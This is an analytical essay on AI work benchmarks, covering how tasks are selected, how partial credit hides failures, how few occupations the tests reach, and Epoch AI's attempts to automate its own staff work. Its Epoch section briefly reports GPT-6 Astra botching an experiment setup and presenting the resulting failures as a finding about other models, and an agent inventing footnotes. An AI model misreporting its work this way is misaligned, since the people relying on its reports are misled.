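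Even with enough time, professionals would probably pass some tasks easily and often fail others. A trained engineer who ran the mold simulation correctly should get the right figures, because the software calculates them. A radiologist would be less certain to pass the task that shows nine chest X-rays, each with an area of collapsed lung marked by two readers. The model has to choose the better marking on each X-ray, and it gets full credit only if all nine choices match the hidden answers. A radiologist who matched them 95% of the time would get all nine right in 63% of attempts (0.95⁹), and one who matched them 85% of the time would do so in only 23%.

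Faulty tasks may also lower the scores. They are common among the tasks that models keep failing, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. A committee checks the reference answers and tolerances in Agents' Last Exam, which should catch many mistakes, but a review is a weaker check than having an expert redo the task. Experts who redid some APEX-Agents tasks found faults that several rounds of review had missed.

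A near-zero score on the hardest tier therefore shows that the models tested could not produce these results, but it doesn't show how many professionals could. Having one person spend a week on each of the 38 tasks would cost about $180,000 at the $119 an hour that TasteVal assumed for its experts. That is expensive for a university project, but testing people on even ten of the tasks would give a rough idea of how often they succeed.

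Sun and colleagues had AI models classify Claude Opus 4.7's failures. The models attributed 30% to a wrong strategy, 25% to a lack of domain knowledge, 17% to stopping early and 10% to delivering the wrong format. Sun and colleagues concluded that a lack of domain knowledge was the main obstacle, although wrong strategies were more common. A manager could often fix an early stop or a wrong format with a short message, but the model gets no second chance in the test.

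### Epoch's staff tasks

Epoch AI has taken a more direct approach and tried to replace some of its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a researcher's first attempt, in February, with three tasks:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that the researcher would rather have started again.
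- ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in AI agent, copied an article into a publishing site but invented the footnotes.

In October, Epoch AI extended the idea to six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research articles. The criteria are the ones Epoch would use to judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that the model could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

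The models' mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about those models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still made a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

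None of the work met the standard; according to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. Employees' drafts need revision too, so this failure is milder than it sounds. The researcher in the February test gave Claude two rounds of comments because his own drafts usually get two rounds. The larger problem was that Claude's new drafts fixed some faults but introduced others.

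In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. A pass/fail result can hide a lot of progress, since a model that met 95% of the criteria would fail just like one that met 65%.

### Why 65% of the criteria isn't 65% of the way

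The criteria that models meet may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and a model's draft meets 13 of its 20 criteria, which scores 65% regardless of which seven it misses. Checking the draft takes two hours. If the seven are the hard part and take six hours to fix, the employee saves two hours, or 20%. If they are formatting faults that take one hour to fix, the employee saves seven hours.

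An average score also doesn't show how many pieces of work are ready to use. On the Near-Term tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 65% and fully passed 38%. On Epoch's tasks, the leaders also averaged 65%, but no output was acceptable as it stood. The two tests score work differently, but the results show that a model can earn the same partial credit whether it completes some tasks fully or leaves faults in all of them. The first kind of model would be much more useful to an employer.

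### Tests built from what models can't do

Models score near zero on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam partly because of how its tasks were selected. Sun and colleagues describe the tier as the hardest tasks, on which most set-ups pass nothing, so a low score for the models of the time was almost guaranteed. Other benchmark makers also select or adjust tasks for difficulty. Mercor kept the accounting tasks from the companies where models did worst, and Brand and Burnham report that the company used AI models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less like ordinary work this had made the tasks.

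A test made only of tasks that models fail can greatly understate what models can do. Suppose an old model can do 60 of 100 typical tasks, and a benchmark keeps only the other 40. The old model scores zero on the benchmark. A newer model that can do 80 of the original 100 tasks, including 20 of the 40, scores 50%.

Selection can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model solves each task on 30% of its attempts, and the makers drop every task it solves on the first try. On a second try, it will solve about 30% of the remaining tasks, so its score rises from zero to 30% even though the model hasn't improved. Testing many models before choosing the tasks, as Sun and colleagues did, makes this effect smaller.

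Dropping tasks after models have solved them also lowers scores. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If the task had stayed as the twelfth and received full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The effect will grow if Epoch keeps removing solved tasks, and the average could fall while models improve. A running count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to models, now one in 12, would be a better record of automation.

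Replacing solved tasks keeps a test from saturating, but a score on the remaining tasks applies only to them. Readers can't use it to estimate how much of a job AI can do unless the test's makers also report what they left out.

### How little of the economy the tests reach

Benchmarks also leave out most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used an AI judge to match the questions in 29 benchmarks with O*NET's list of 18,797 work tasks. It counted a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions matched it. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, in 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

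The benchmarks mostly cover occupations that pay well or employ many people. They cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 in the group that includes doctors and nurses. They include many of the tasks that lawyers do but almost none that legal secretaries do, though AI could affect both jobs to a similar degree.

Much of the uncovered 90% is physical work, which a computer test couldn't cover. Mercor also left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved, so AI may already do some of the uncovered work well. It required every benchmark except its own to have at least 25 public tasks, so it excluded the Remote Labor Index, which has only ten. Mercor calls the results provisional and says that its incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. It sells expert-written tasks, so it gains if AI developers want to fill the gaps.

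Agents' Last Exam claims to cover all 55 of its fields, but often with very few public tasks. Version 1.1 has 19 public tasks in business and finance, two in law and one in the social sciences. Readers can infer almost nothing about a model's ability in a whole field from its result on one task.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. Their test covers 11 areas where they think the strongest models matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. This choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but it can't show how much of ordinary office work AI can do.

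### High scores and slow economic effects

Epoch AI pointed out in a February article that models had matched experts on GDPval while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. It attributed this gap to benchmark makers choosing clean tasks with clear answers, because benchmarks have to be quick to run and grade. It compared this to "searching under the streetlight". METR's time horizons for visual computer use, for instance, were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. At those ratios, a five-hour horizon would become three to eight minutes.

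In their review from the same month, Brand and Burnham add that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index give the model one fixed request, without the usual back-and-forth about what the client wants. If models master such tests, Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more time planning and checking rather than lose whole jobs to AI.

Hong and colleagues' results support part of this argument, because models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment. METR found a similar difference between tasks that a program can check and tasks that people have to judge. But the best models still fail more than half of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, even though a program can check the results of nearly all of them. Part of the difficulty is unfamiliar software. About a third of the public tasks are meant for programs with a graphical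 interface, but the agents mostly tried to use typed commands instead.

The best evidence against the view that AI progress is slow is how quickly models have improved on tests they used to fail. The pass rate on the original tasks of Agents' Last Exam rose from 24% to 38% within months, and the top score on APEX-Agents 1.1 has also risen since September. Both sets of tasks are public, so tuning models to them may have contributed to these gains. But the top score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects are almost all private, rose more than sixfold.

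Some experienced users also report a large change. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, though no longer because of simple errors. These are one early user's impressions, and his definition leaves out most jobs, because they involve more than computer work.

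Models can improve quickly while their economic effects come slowly. Hong and colleagues suggest that much of the economic gain comes only when a model's work is good enough to use without a person fixing it. Until then, a rise from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 90% may save some time, but an employee still has to check everything. Epoch's chart task fits this account, since staff began to automate it once the model could usually do it alone. But it is one small task at an organization that studies AI, and other employers may take much longer to change how they work.

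Fully automating some tasks has a limited effect while people still do the rest. If AI took over work that fills 30% of an employee's hours, and using it took none of the employee's time, the employee could produce at most 1.43 times as much (1/0.7). At 90% of the hours, the limit would be ten times as much. Most of the gain would therefore come from automating the last tasks, which benchmarks may not include. In an example from Epoch's February article, a model writes better podcast questions than the host, and the show's quality then depends on how well the host follows up on the answers during the recording.
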